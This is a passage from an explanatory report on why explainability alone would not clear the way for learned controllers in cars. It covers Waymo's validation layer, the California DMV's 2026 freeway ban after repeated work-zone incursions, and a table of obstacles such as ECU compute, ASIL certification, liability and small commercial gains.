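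Waymo treats opacity as a problem. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says "You can't build trust with a black box" and warns that people find it hard to understand the decisions of a network that goes straight from pixels to steering commands. Waymo's models therefore produce a list of objects and a layout of the road in addition to the path, and other software can check this list and layout. A separate layer in the car then tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. This layer also uses AI, so parts of the system remain opaque. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it competes with companies that rely on single end-to-end systems. Its head of onboard software argued against such systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

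The cars operate in California under a deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The permit rules have relied largely on the manufacturer's own tests and its certification that the cars are safe. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred the cars from freeways.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and in June filed a recall report describing more than a dozen drives into closed work zones. It later resumed the service. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

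A California DMV spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 site involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

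The DMV therefore acted on repeated behaviour. Before lifting the restriction, it wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Knowing why the cars entered the closures would presumably help Waymo's engineers fix the problem. But one round of corrections has already failed, so a plausible explanation is unlikely to satisfy the DMV without evidence that the new fix works.

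The validation layer evidently did not keep the cars out of the closure either. Waymo has not published a reason. One possibility is that the layer relies on the same representation of the road as the driving model, and if the closure is missing from it, the path breaks no rule that the layer can check.

### Obstacles that explanations would leave in place

Even with a perfect explanation of a neural engine or gearbox controller, a carmaker would still face most of the following obstacles.

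| Obstacle | Would better explanations remove it? |
|---|---|
| ECU memory and computing time | No, and explaining commands in the car would add to the load |
| Restricted access to ECU software | No |
| Errors in the simulator | No, though an implausible response can prompt a check |
| No proof of stability | Only if the explanation is exact enough to analyse together with the vehicle |
| Rewards set by hand | No, but they can reveal a bad compromise |
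| No accepted route to an ASIL | Partly |
| Liability | Partly |
| Small gains over a mature calibration | No |

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for control functions than for driving systems. A simple network with 10,000 parameters, the top of ETAS's range, needs about 10 kilobytes of memory at one byte per parameter and about 10,000 multiplications per command. Those multiplications take 0.2 milliseconds on a processor that can do 50 million a second. An exact SHAP calculation for 13 inputs would run the network once for every combination of actual and baseline values, which is 2¹³ = 8,192 runs, or about 1.6 seconds per command.

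Larger networks are harder to fit on a microcontroller. Dickie's slides show an image-classification network that takes tens of milliseconds per image on one, and the faster versions need more working memory. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) lists the usual remedies: storing numbers less precisely, removing connections and distilling the network into a smaller one. Each can change the output, so dSPACE advises comparing the converted code with the original model. It also recommends translating the network into ordinary C code, because a general-purpose interpreter takes up memory and makes the timing harder to predict.

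Restricted access mostly affects outsiders such as Kampmeier and colleagues, since the carmaker or its supplier can change the ECU's software. It may explain why university prototypes don't reach production, but not why carmakers' own projects would fail to.

Explaining the network is not enough to rule out simulator error or instability, because both also depend on the vehicle. If the simulated engine produces less soot at high load than the real one, an accurate explanation will show that the network responds sensibly to the simulated engine. Only measurements on a real engine will expose the error. A readable controller is easier to analyze for stability, but engineers still have to do the analysis, because even the one-line distance controller runs into the car ahead.

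A SHAP plot might show which measurements led Picerno and colleagues' network to lower NOx while raising soot, but someone at the carmaker still has to decide how the reward should weigh one pollutant against the other.

Opacity matters most for the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). An assessor may not accept the substitutes for inspections and walk-throughs, and two of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed doubted that explanations could simply take their place. Certifiers today check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence itself is correct. An explanation method can produce wrong evidence without anyone intending to deceive, so someone would have to check the method too. The interviewees also wanted clear requirements, such as specific metrics, which a standards committee would have to write.

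For liability, an explanation helps a carmaker only if something other than the network's command caused the accident.

The commercial case may be the weakest point. On the diesel engines, learning roughly matched the production calibration or improved on it by a few per cent. The gearbox network's fuel saving looks far better, but it was measured against the controller in a MathWorks example model, which no carmaker had spent years refining. For gains of a few per cent, a carmaker has to pay for a new safety argument and new tests for every variant, and risk a late rejection.

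Opacity does not seem to be the only obstacle. Learning can already produce readable controllers, but no public record has turned up of one in a production car either. Laflamme and colleagues' gear table ran only in simulation, and the diesel map ran only on a rig. Time explains part of this, since the two studies date from 2025 and 2026 and new powertrains take years to develop. But the table and the map also still have known faults, even though both are readable.
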